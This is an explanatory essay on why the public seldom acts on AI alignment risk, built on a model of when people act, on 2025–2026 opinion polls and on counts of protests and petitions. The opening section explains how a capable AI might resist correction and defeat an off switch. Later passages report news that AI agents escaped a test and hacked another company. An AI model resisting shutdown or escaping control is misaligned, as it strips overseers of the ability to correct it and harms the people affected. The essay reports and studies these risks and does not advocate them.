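# Why the public seems apathetic about AI alignment: concern, salience and the sense of making a difference

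## What it means to say the public is apathetic about AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend, especially systems more capable than people. Those who call the public apathetic about it mean that large majorities agree, when pollsters ask, that AI could threaten humanity, but hardly anyone does anything about it. Psychologists, economists and campaigners have offered explanations, some of which have little to do with apathy.

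Alignment is hard partly because of how developers build AI systems. They train a modern system rather than writing out its behaviour as a list of instructions. In training, they adjust a very large set of numbers until the system's outputs score well on some measure, which only stands in for what they want. If the score comes from people's ratings, training favours answers that please people, and these are usually but not always the right answers. A developer who notices the mismatch can train the system again.

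People who fear a catastrophe from AI are worried about systems that would be better than humans at planning, persuading and writing software. Such a system might end up with a goal that its makers did not intend. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and controls more resources, so the system would have a reason to resist correction, and it may be better at resisting than people are at correcting it. An off switch might therefore not work, though newcomers to the problem tend to propose one. Others suggest raising the AI like a child or giving it Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. These examples come from *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, an essay by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development.

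The usual definition of existential risks comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who described them in *The Precipice* (2020) as risks "that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction would destroy that potential, as would a collapse from which civilisation never recovered or a permanent worldwide tyranny. Researchers who count misaligned AI as an existential risk think that people could lose control for good, with no chance to try again.

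Most worry about AI is about something other than alignment. A translator who fears for her job is worried about AI but may never have thought about alignment. Someone else may never have heard the word "alignment" but still fear that machines will escape human control. Engagement with alignment is narrower than either worry, because it means wanting something done about this problem in particular and giving it some time, money or political support.

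### The claim, premise by premise

As an argument, the claim has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People value humanity's future.
2. Many of them accept that AI endangers it.
3. Few of them act.
4. So something blocks the step from concern to action.

Most people seem to value humanity's future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, begins *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) by remarking that few people would prefer to destroy the world, other things being equal. But he also reports anecdotally that he has met people who would never hurt a child and who say, on hearing of an extinction risk, that perhaps the species doesn't deserve to survive. In the second chapter of *The Precipice*, Ord imagines that astronomers have found an asteroid with a better than 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity later this century. He argues that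 nobody would need to debate whether to build a defence against it. Ord infers that people are indifferent to existential risks mainly because they do not yet believe in them, and much less because they doubt that extinction would matter.

If Ord is right, the premise about value holds, but the premise about acceptance is doubtful. A person can agree with a pollster's sentence about AI and human extinction without believing it the way she would believe an astronomer. Other people have considered the matter and disagree. In 2023 a group of prominent technologists signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Lazar, Narayanan and Howard (2023) questioned the urgency in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* Someone who read both and sided with the critics has thought more about AI risk than most people, but will still be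 counted among those who did nothing.

Whether few people act depends on which acts one counts. PauseAI suggests writing a letter, going to a protest, giving money or joining a community. Counting only the people who do these things would miss a voter whose choice was decided by a candidate's views on AI.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if people who value the future and think it is in danger would normally do something about it. People seldom state this assumption, and it is doubtful. Many people consider nuclear war a real possibility and the worst thing that could happen, yet have never even written a letter about it, and it would be odd to explain every such case by a mental block.

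### Apathy and what resembles it

Apathy, in the strict sense, means not caring about an outcome. Suppose Alan has read about the danger from AI, thinks it quite likely, and knows of a group that meets near his house. He is apathetic if the end of humanity doesn't trouble him.

Five people might do nothing about AI alignment for five different reasons. Beth does nothing out of ignorance, because she has never heard that people might lose control of AI. Carlos has heard this but disbelieves it; he thinks it is science fiction. Dana believes it and sometimes lies awake over it, but she is resigned because she is sure that nothing will stop the companies. Ed believes it too, but he trusts engineers and officials to handle it, as they do with aircraft. Farah would gladly give up an evening a week to help, but she has found no way to do so.

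A researcher who counted letters, donations and protests would record zero for all six people, but the remedies have little in common. Information might move Beth but would do nothing for Farah, and another frightening article could easily make Dana feel worse. Dana feels too small to affect such a big problem, a feeling that PauseAI compares to receiving a cancer diagnosis.

Ed's trust may also be misplaced, because some of the people he is leaving the problem to think it belongs to someone else. Bayesian Investor's *The Precipice* (2020), a blogger's review of Ord's book, quotes Ord as saying that when he raised existential risk with senior politicians and civil servants, they showed "genuine deep concern" but also felt that the greatest risks facing humanity were "above my pay grade".

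### Where engagement can fail

People usually act on a danger only after they have heard of it, believed it is real, started to worry about it, and ranked it above their other concerns. They can stop at any of these steps. PauseAI similarly describes the risk as hard to bring up, believe, understand and act on. The difficulty of bringing it up is also part of why some people haven't heard of it, since politicians who expect to be laughed at will talk about something else.

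Losses at each step compound. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 900 of a thousand people have heard of the danger. If six in ten of those believe in it, 540 remain, and if six in ten of the believers worry, 324 remain. If one in ten of the worried ranks the danger among the most pressing problems, that leaves 32, and if a fifth of them act, there are about six activists. So a population can mostly believe in a danger while almost nobody acts on it, even if everyone is thinking normally. The largest proportional loss may come at the ranking step, well after belief.

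Bayesian Investor, a blogger who reviewed Ord's book, is a real example of failure at that point. He had meant to give the review high priority but published it nearly eight months late because the pandemic and politics felt more urgent. He admitted that they felt that way partly because other people were talking about them so much, and that this was not quite a good enough reason.

The order is not strict. Someone may go to a demonstration because a friend is going, and start worrying on the way home.

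### A rule for when a person acts

All these explanations can fit under one rule, adapted from the calculus of voting, which the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook published in 1968 in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*. They started from the puzzle that voting takes a little time and one vote almost never decides an election, so a person who votes only to affect the result seems to be wasting that time. Wikisum's *Riker and Ordeshook*, a set of graduate students' study notes, gives the first version of the equation as R = BP − C, where R is the reward of voting, B the benefit of having one's candidate win, P the probability that one's vote matters and C the cost of voting. The economist Anthony Downs had put P at one in 100 million when there are 100 million voters, which makes R negative for almost any C. Riker and Ordeshook added a term D for the sense of civic duty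 and the satisfaction of taking part, which makes the equation R = BP − C + D.

Adapted to a catastrophe, the rule is that a person acts when

p × V × d + b > c

Here p is the probability she assigns to the catastrophe, V is how much averting it matters to her, and d is the share of the danger she thinks her act removes. The personal reward of taking part, b, comes from duty, company and self-respect. Riker and Ordeshook call this reward D, which is different from the d here. The cost, c, includes whatever else she would have done with the time, as well as embarrassment. PauseAI quotes the computer scientist Jeff Clune as saying that it was once "almost dangerous from a career perspective" to admit to being worried.

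All the terms are the person's own estimates, which may be wrong. For instance, Wikisum notes that people tend to overestimate the chance that their vote will count.

Whether acting seems worthwhile depends heavily on V. Suppose a woman thinks the catastrophe has a 5 per cent chance of happening and that joining a campaign would remove a billionth of the danger. If V is only the value she sets on her own life, say $10 million, then p × V × d is 0.05 × 10,000,000 × 0.000000001 dollars, or a twentieth of a cent, which is too little to justify any effort. If she sets the same value on each of 8 billion lives, the product is $4 million, and she ought to put joining ahead of almost everything else. Most people presumably care about strangers more than the first calculation allows and less than the second requires. Both calculations are compatible with the premise that people value humanity's future,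 so that premise alone cannot show whether their inaction is puzzling.

Warnings about AI usually focus on p × V, the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by how bad it would be. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, and complains that even well-qualified commentators on AI have overlooked this. PauseAI does this multiplication for extinction, and argues that a 1 per cent chance of 8 billion deaths should weigh as much as the certain death of 80 million people. Both arguments give a society reason to attend to the danger, but they leave out d, the difference one person's action would make, so they don't give a particular citizen reason to think that her letter would reduce the danger.

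The explanations for inaction enter the rule in different places.

| Explanation | Where it enters |
|---|---|
| Ignorance; low salience | Before the rule: the question never comes up |
| Disbelief, doubt, avoidance | p |
| Apathy; feeling that does not grow with the number of lives | V |
| Resignation; a low sense of efficacy | d |
| Trust in experts | p, if they will remove the danger; d, if they leave nothing for her to add |
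| Leaving it to others | d: she gains from their efforts whether or not she joins in |
| Lack of a channel | c, which becomes very high |
| More pressing concerns | c, as time and money that would have gone elsewhere |
| Lack of company or recognition | b |

Only V concerns apathy in the strict sense. Salience is how readily the danger comes to mind unprompted and how heavily it then weighs against other matters. It determines whether a person ever asks the question that the rule answers. Someone could have good reason, by her own standards, to act but never consider it because she is preoccupied with other concerns, such as her mortgage.

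The weakest term in the rule is b. In 2006, Ordeshook called the original article's data weak and recalled the objection that its duty term had made voting rational only by turning rationality into a tautology. The same could happen here if b is whatever made a person act, because the rule would then fit every case without explaining any of them. An appeal to b therefore needs evidence other than the act itself, such as what people said about duty beforehand. The rule also can't predict what a given individual will do. According to Wikisum, critics of the original pointed out that it showed only how changes in each term shift the chance of voting. The rule is still useful for sorting explanations. And the chance of making a difference does seem to matter to people even when it is tiny, since supporters of small parties often switch to a candidate who can win, which would make no sense if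 they voted from duty alone.

### Where the claim comes from

Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection for scholars, addressed a question that people had put to him: if some existential risk is real, why aren't more people doing something about it? He listed possible answers from experimental psychology. Many of them concern p, such as that people are overconfident and over-optimistic, and that they cannot remember an extinction. He also suggests that people prefer good causes with a higher chance of success, which is about d, and that they can buy moral satisfaction more cheaply from other charities, which is about b. His last suggestion is that people are asking why nobody else is acting, and looking to others for the answer while trying to appear calm.

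He cautioned that there was not yet any experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk, so he was extrapolating from studies of other things. He also warned against diagnosing a bias in people before showing that they have their facts wrong. Any account of why the public "fails" to act on AI assumes that the danger is real enough to deserve action, and psychology cannot establish that.

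Ord writes about neglect by whole societies, which he measures by spending. In his second chapter, he estimates that the world spends more each year on ice cream than on ensuring that its own technologies do not destroy it. When he wrote, tens of millions of dollars went to reducing existential risk from AI, while billions went to making AI more capable. His explanation is largely economic and political, and it does not require any citizen to be indifferent. Protection from extinction is a public good for the whole planet and for later generations, so markets undersupply it and each government has an incentive to let others pay. Politicians also focus on whatever will matter before the next election. A minister's lecture that the Australian Treasury (2026) published in May 2026 has since applied this argument to extinction risk, with advanced AI as the first case.

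Yudkowsky and Ord were both writing before 2023, the year in which, according to Lazar and colleagues, extinction risk from AI "went mainstream". Until then it was reasonable to suppose that most people had not heard of the danger, but that is now harder to defend. Ord did not think the neglect was permanent. He observes that lobbying works best when the benefits go to a small group, whereas protection from extinction benefits everyone. But he points to the abolition of slavery and to the environmental and animal-rights movements as cases in which citizens took up the plight of others and held their leaders to account.

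## Stated concern: what people say about AI and human survival

The claim that the public is apathetic assumes that many people believe AI endangers humanity. Most of the evidence that they do comes from opinion polls, which measure stated concern, the worry people report when asked about a named danger. American pollsters asked about this danger repeatedly in September and October 2026, when AI was in the news. Over the summer, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. A researcher at Anthropic, a rival developer, had publicly resigned over fears that AI might wipe out humanity. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69 per cent said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say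 AI firms not doing enough*. Most respondents had therefore probably heard about the subject before a pollster asked about it.

### The polls of September and October 2026

The highest figure, 73 per cent, comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 30 September 2026. Asked how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 38 per cent of American adults said they were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Another 14 per cent were not so concerned, and 11 per cent were not concerned at all.

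The London firm Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for the news outlet Politico from 13 to 15 September, asking how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that 17 per cent believed AI would almost certainly do so, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent saw a moderate risk. These groups add up to 63 per cent, but the largest of them saw only a moderate risk.

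In a six-day online Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, 62 per cent of 3,526 registered voters said that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, according to the Reuters report in CNA, *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. Roughly the same share said so in August 2025.

A week later, another large poll produced a much lower number. Between 9 and 13 October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults to rate the risk of several possible consequences of AI's growth. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which carries ABC's report, puts the share who saw a high risk of human extinction at 33 per cent. Far more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73 per cent), many jobs disappearing (65 per cent) and people losing the ability to make their own decisions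 without AI (62 per cent).

Two more polls covered control of AI but not extinction. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In October, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the same poll, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly.

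The Reuters/Ipsos and ABC polls each have a margin of sampling error of about 2 percentage points, which is too small to explain a gap as wide as the one between 33 and 73 per cent. Most of the gap probably comes from how the questions were worded.

### How the wording changes the answer

Two slightly older polls asked whether the catastrophe was likely. YouGov polled 1,770 adults for Yahoo from 23 to 27 October 2025, and 53 per cent said it was somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity" (Android Central, *AI can do a lot of things*, 2025). But when the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, only 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

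| What respondents said | Share | Poll | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AI carries at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% | Politico/Public First, September 2026 | The Blaze |
| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% of voters | Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | CNA |
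| It is somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% | Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Android Central |
| AI carries a significant risk of destroying humanity, or will almost certainly do so | 37% | Politico/Public First, September 2026 | The Blaze |
| The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | The Pulse of NH |
| It is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% of voters | The Argument, May–June 2026 | Jain |
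| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | Politico/Public First, September 2026 | The Blaze |

Much of this spread could appear even if people's opinions were fixed. Suppose Grace thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone. She can honestly tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, because 2 per cent is a lot when everybody's life is at stake, and tell Reuters that AI could put humankind at risk. She can also tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely, and she might tell ABC that the risk isn't high. With the same opinion, she would count as worried in the first two polls but not in the other two.

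Agreeing that AI "could" threaten humanity only means accepting that it is possible, which is a much weaker claim than denying that it ever could. Leaving out a deadline makes agreement easier still. In Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), three in four Democrats and the same share of Republicans believed that AI could "eventually" threaten the existence of the human race. A person could believe that and still expect no such threat for 500 years.

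Wording also matters when the same people answer every version. Government Technology reported that in one survey, 47 per cent said AI was bad for humanity, 58 per cent feared it could risk the future of humankind, and 67 per cent feared it would have uncontrollable consequences. The figures appear to come from the Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, since they match those in Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), which describes a random sample of 4,446 adults. The statement about "uncontrollable consequences", which could mean extinction or a flood of fake videos, was the vaguest and got the most agreement.

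It is harder to explain why 53 per cent of YouGov's respondents thought destruction likely when only 27 per cent of The Argument's did. The questions were nearly the same. One poll sampled adults and the other registered voters, and they were seven months apart, but neither difference looks big enough to halve the figure. The explanation may be that YouGov's respondents were rating a series of predictions, and people tend to agree with whatever is on a list. In the same sample, 61 per cent also thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence".

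### How highly people rank preventing extinction

None of these questions measures how much people care about humanity's survival compared with other good causes. The psychologists Matthew Coleman, Lucius Caviola, Joshua Lewis and Geoffrey Goodwin studied this in *How Important is the End of Humanity?* (2023), which reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. Participants considered preventing extinction a global priority and thought that society should spend far more on it, but they did not put it above all other important issues.

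The researchers also asked how likely human extinction was this century, and the median American estimate was 5 per cent from all causes, not only AI. Participants said the chance would need to be about 30 per cent before preventing extinction became the highest priority. Reasoned arguments for giving more weight to preventing extinction did little to change their judgments.

These results support the premise that people value humanity's future, but they also make inaction less puzzling. Participants gave both the probability p and a rough indication of the value V in the rule for when a person acts. Someone who believes the chance of extinction is 5 per cent, and thinks it would have to be six times higher to be the top priority, is consistent when she puts hospitals or schools first. She may be wrong, since by PauseAI's multiplication a 5 per cent chance of extinction counts as 400 million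 deaths, and few other causes involve so many. If so, her mistake is in how she weighs a small chance of a vast loss, rather than indifference. The finding that people want more spent on prevention is weaker evidence, because participants were allocating society's money rather than their own.

### What people have in mind when they worry

Someone can fear that AI will destroy humanity without thinking of misalignment. For example, they may fear that a terrorist will use an AI system to design a weapon. That system would be doing what its user intends, so making AI follow its users' intentions more closely would not stop him. When people had to choose between the two fears in a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 per cent said they were concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing the harm.

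The 33 per cent includes only people who fear autonomous agents more, and many of the others may fear them too. In the CBS poll, respondents could express both worries. CBS News reported that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, which is the fear closest to misalignment, but even more worried about what people would do with it.

People mention it even less when they answer in their own words. Civiqs, a polling firm, surveyed more than 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025, and two-thirds of them did not trust AI to be safe. According to *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), their main reasons were that AI produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can misuse it and that it isn't subject to enough control and regulation. The last reason could include losing control of AI, but it sounds more like a complaint about missing rules. Open answers are better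 evidence of what people have in mind than choices from a list of dangers, because nobody suggested the answers to them. But the survey took place before AI agents had broken into another company's computers, and people might answer differently now.

Many people expect AI to cause harm in everyday life. In a survey of 1,320 adults from June and July 2026, reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 69 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, 61 per cent on children's safety online and 58 per cent on jobs. CNA reported that 84 per cent of voters in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll saw AI as a threat to American workers. That is 22 points more than the share who thought it could put humankind's future at risk.

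Some of the worries people report are hard to classify. An AI system that hacks a secure network may be obeying a criminal or pursuing a goal of its own, and the 73 per cent who told ABC that the risk of hacking was high could have meant either. Support for keeping AI "under human control" is just as ambiguous, and about as many people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to protect workers. One respondent, a Minnesota truck driver named Ron Theusch, said his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the film *The Terminator*, in which, he said, "the robots came back and killed everybody", and added that he didn't know where AI was going to land. A pollster could correctly record him as worried about AI, about jobs or about losing control, but he didn't describe the problem that alignment researchers work on.

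### Support for a pause and for regulation

Large majorities want rules for AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it. In October, 80 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans told Reuters and Ipsos that they favoured stricter regulation. Support isn't limited to the United States. Axios cites a KPMG study from 2023 in which 71 per cent of people across 17 major countries thought AI regulation necessary, and a separate survey in which 62 per cent of British adults wanted laws and regulations on the use of AI. Both are older than the American polls. People can also want regulation for reasons other than the risk of extinction.

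Support falls when the proposal is to pause AI development. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent wanted a pause to reduce the risks, 31 per cent wanted development to continue unabated and 22 per cent didn't know, according to The Blaze. Among respondents grouped by their 2024 presidential vote, 58 per cent of those on the left and 44 per cent of those on the right favoured a pause. Since 63 per cent of the sample saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, at least 15 per cent must have seen such a risk and still not chosen a pause, even though choosing one in a poll would have taken no effort. They may think that a pause would fail, or that a country which paused would lose to one that didn't.

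The options offered also affect the answers. When Quinnipiac offered four positions on the pace of AI development, 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 per cent chose to slow down. Some of those who chose slowing down would probably have backed a pause if the only alternative had been to carry on. A ban can get more support than either position when the question offers no milder option. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) report in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* that 63 per cent of US adults in 2023 supported banning AI that is smarter than humans. Sixty-nine per cent supported banning sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences, so some of the opposition may be to artificial minds in general.

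Pollsters have also asked people to choose between caution and competition with other countries. In December 2025, 8 in 10 of the 1,001 registered voters in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* preferred a careful approach, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 per cent for the United States to stay ahead. So most respondents preferred caution even when reminded that it could mean falling behind other countries. But neither poll asked respondents to consider what they would have to give up themselves, and few people would oppose developing AI "safely and responsibly".

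People who fear for their jobs have reason to support slowing or pausing AI development, as do people who fear extinction, so the number of supporters doesn't measure how many people care about alignment.

### Whether the answers express beliefs

Many respondents may have had no view about AI and extinction until a pollster asked for one. The political scientist Philip Converse raised this worry about polls in general in the 1960s. He found that when interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions two years apart, many of the answers changed as if at random, and he concluded that the people who gave them had no real opinion.

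The YouGov poll is the best evidence for this reading. In it, 61 per cent thought AI would probably never surpass human intelligence, and 63 per cent thought it would probably become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it. These add up to 124 per cent, so at least 24 per cent of the sample said both. Someone who had thought it through would be unlikely to choose both, although the statements don't strictly contradict each other, since something less intelligent than a person can still be hard to control.

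The share of people who express no view also varies between polls. When Reuters and Ipsos asked in September whether slowing AI development would be good or bad, about a third were unsure or didn't answer. Only 2 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer about human survival. The questions differ, but the gap suggests that some people who would readily say "not sure" will pick a level of concern if they have to.

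In the Politico poll, 17 per cent said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, which would represent more than 40 million American adults. This result is also hard to take literally. Some respondents probably meant it, but others may have chosen the strongest answer to show that they dislike AI or the companies that make it, and online samples usually include a few people who click without reading.

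Party loyalty may also affect the answers. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 61 per cent of Americans said that AI posed risks to humanity, including 70 per cent of Trump voters and 60 per cent of Biden voters (Daily Maverick, 2023). By October 2026, President Trump had called the warnings a "hoax", and Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction, by 40 per cent to 24. The questions were different, so wording may explain part of the reversal, but it is what one would expect if some people take their view of AI from politicians they trust.

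There is also good evidence that people do have opinions about AI. They don't agree with every claim a poll puts to them. Twice as many of ABC's respondents saw a high risk of hacking as saw a high risk of extinction, and support falls as the claims get stronger, both within the Politico poll and across most of the others. Their opinions also last. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and compared their answers about AI's effect on the United States over the next ten years. The correlation was 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. The correlation for how often the same people said they used AI, which is a matter of fact, was 0.66. Opinions made up on the spot would have been much less stable.

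This finding concerns AI's overall effect, and the survey had no question about extinction. For extinction, the only evidence is that totals have stayed stable, which is much weaker. In 2023, 2025 and 2026, about three-fifths of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that AI could endanger humanity, but a total can stay the same while individuals switch sides in both directions. If people were following the evidence, it is also odd that the figure hardly moved between August 2025 and October 2026, when AI agents hacked a company and researchers resigned in alarm. Perhaps those who were open to the idea already agreed that AI "could" threaten humanity, and the news could only make them surer, which a yes-or-no question would miss.

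Polls about regulation are more consistent. In the summer, 68 per cent told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and in October about two-thirds told ABC that the federal government was not doing enough. By contrast, two similar questions about whether AI would destroy humanity got 53 and 27 per cent. The most likely explanation is that most Americans are consistently uneasy about AI and want someone to restrain it, but only estimate the chance that it will kill everyone when a pollster asks, so the wording affects their answer. Pollsters could test this by asking the same people twice about extinction, with a date and a numerical scale.

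## Revealed concern: what people do, and what inaction can prove

People can tell a pollster in a few seconds that AI might end humanity, without committing to anything. Economists have long preferred to infer what people want from what they give up to get it. Paul Samuelson proposed this approach, later known as revealed preference, in 1938. If a shopper buys apples when she could have had pears for the same money, she reveals that she prefers apples, whatever she says about pears. Revealed concern about AI is concern that can be inferred from the time, money or votes people give up because of it.

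Economists trust what people do more than what they say, mainly because acting means giving something up. A survey respondent loses nothing if she exaggerates her worry or makes up her mind while the interviewer is reading out the options. Someone who gives $100 to a campaign can't spend it on anything else, so she has a reason to be sure that she wants to give it.

We can infer the shopper's preference from her choice only if the pears were on sale and she knew what her options were. The philosopher Daniel Hausman illustrates the need for knowledge with Romeo, who kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. His choice doesn't reveal that he would rather die than live with her. Nobody has offered the public a future with safe AI and said what they would have to give up for it, so it is unclear what people are turning down when they take no action.

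### How far words run ahead of deeds

People tend to promise more in a survey than they later give. Economists call this hypothetical bias, and measure it by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what people pay when the experimenter takes the money. John List and Craig Gallet pooled 29 such experiments in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (2001) and found that people overstated their payments by a factor of about three on average.

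James Murphy and colleagues got a smaller figure in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005). Across comparisons from 28 studies that elicited promises and payments by the same method, the median ratio of promise to payment was 1.35. A few ratios were very large, which raises an average but hardly affects a median. List and Gallet found more exaggeration for public goods than for things people take home, and Murphy and colleagues found weak evidence of the same. Protection from AI is a public good, so promises to pay for it would probably be more exaggerated than most.

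But people who answered the polls on AI didn't promise to do anything, so a respondent who says she is very concerned and then does nothing hasn't broken a promise. Psychologists' research on attitudes and behaviour is more relevant here. Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard (1979) asked women about their attitudes to birth control and checked two years later whether they had used the pill. Women's attitudes to birth control in general barely predicted whether they had used it, with a correlation of 0.08. Their attitudes to using the pill during those two years predicted it much better, with a correlation of 0.57. A general worry about AI is likewise a poor guide to whether someone will join a march through London on a particular Saturday, even if the worry is sincere.

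People also often fail to act on their intentions. When Paschal Sheeran reviewed studies of health behaviour such as exercise and cancer screening in 2002, he found that about half of the people who intended to act did not. These people knew what to do and expected to benefit from it themselves, neither of which is usually true of someone worried about AI.

### Signatures, marches, letters and gifts

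Most counts of action on AI's extinction risk come from the campaigners who organised it. They have a reason to report high numbers, but the numbers they report are small.

Signing a statement is the easiest of these acts. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. More than 15,000 people had signed by the end of the first day, and by June 2026 the institute counted 134,015 signatures. The institute says it verifies email addresses, filters out duplicates and has a member of staff review the signatures it publishes. But plex (2025), in the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence*, suggested that the total also seemed to include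 signatures from the campaigning site Eko, where the checks looked lighter. A 2019 petition to cancel Brexit on the UK Parliament's website, meant only for British citizens and UK residents, collected more than 6 million signatures, about 45 times as many as the statement.

Fewer people have marched. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people at a march past AI companies' London offices on 28 February 2026, and called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports that the organisers estimated up to 500 people at what appears to be the same march. Both figures overstate how many people came because of the risk of extinction. PauseAI UK, which co-organised the march, says that half the marchers came with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the harms AI already causes. A commenter on PauseAI UK's account pointed out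 that this leaves about 150. A speaker told the crowd that they had come with different concerns, including labour, art and democracy, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’ A nascent AI protest coalition*.

Marches in San Francisco were about as big. The organiser, Michaël Trazzi, counted nearly 200 people in March 2026. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reports about 400 people at his next march, on 11 July, some of them protesting about rents and job cuts. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, puts the July crowd at just over 200.

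News of the danger does not seem to be enough to bring out a large crowd. In September 2026, most Americans said they were following the AI companies' calls for a slowdown, but only dozens marched in San Francisco that month, according to Mediafax's *„Extincția este pe masă”*, a Romanian report. Hundreds also marched in London some time after OpenAI's agents hacked into another company that summer, and several told reporters they feared extinction (Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* has the interviews). PauseAI UK says attendance at its protests has roughly doubled every seven months, but a commenter who went through the earlier turnouts saw no clear exponential trend.

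The movement against nuclear weapons is a fairer comparison than most, because nuclear war also threatens everyone and no single marcher could have prevented it. On 12 June 1982, about a million people rallied in New York for disarmament, roughly 3,000 times as many as marched in London in February 2026.

Writing to a lawmaker takes more effort than signing a petition but less than marching. ControlAI (2026), a group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, counted more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers between December 2024 and January 2026. They came from just over 30,000 people, an average of about five each. Those senders are roughly one adult in 10,000 across the two countries, though the count leaves out anyone who wrote without the group's tools. ControlAI later counted more than 195,000 messages. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission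 received about 22 million comments on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, but the remaining 4 million are about 20 times ControlAI's later total.

Donations are the weakest evidence of public concern, because a few rich donors can supply most of a cause's money. PauseAI UK spends about £100,000 a year, while the Donkey Sanctuary, a British charity, takes in tens of millions. When PauseAI UK began to seek its own donors, all of its money so far had come from PauseAI Global, which funds new national chapters.

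Some people do take action over AI. More than 800 American community groups are organising against data centres, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. But very few people have acted on the danger of extinction.

### What safety would be worth to people who value their own lives

A count of marchers or donors doesn't show how much action would be reasonable. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) offers a benchmark for spending by asking what Americans would spend to prevent a catastrophe if they treated it like other threats to their lives. His main calculation gives no weight to future generations, so the benchmark doesn't depend on concern for humanity's long-term future.

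American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure comes largely from revealed preference. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job with an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of death, 10,000 such workers together receive $10 million for one expected death. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 the US economy produces per head in a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

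How much to spend also depends on how much safety the money buys. In Jones's model, society chooses an amount x to spend per person so as to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here y is income and u is the satisfaction people get from consuming what is left. The chance of extinction, δ(x), falls as spending rises. V is the value of the rest of people's lives if they survive, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. Society should keep spending until another dollar on safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption, which gives

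s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

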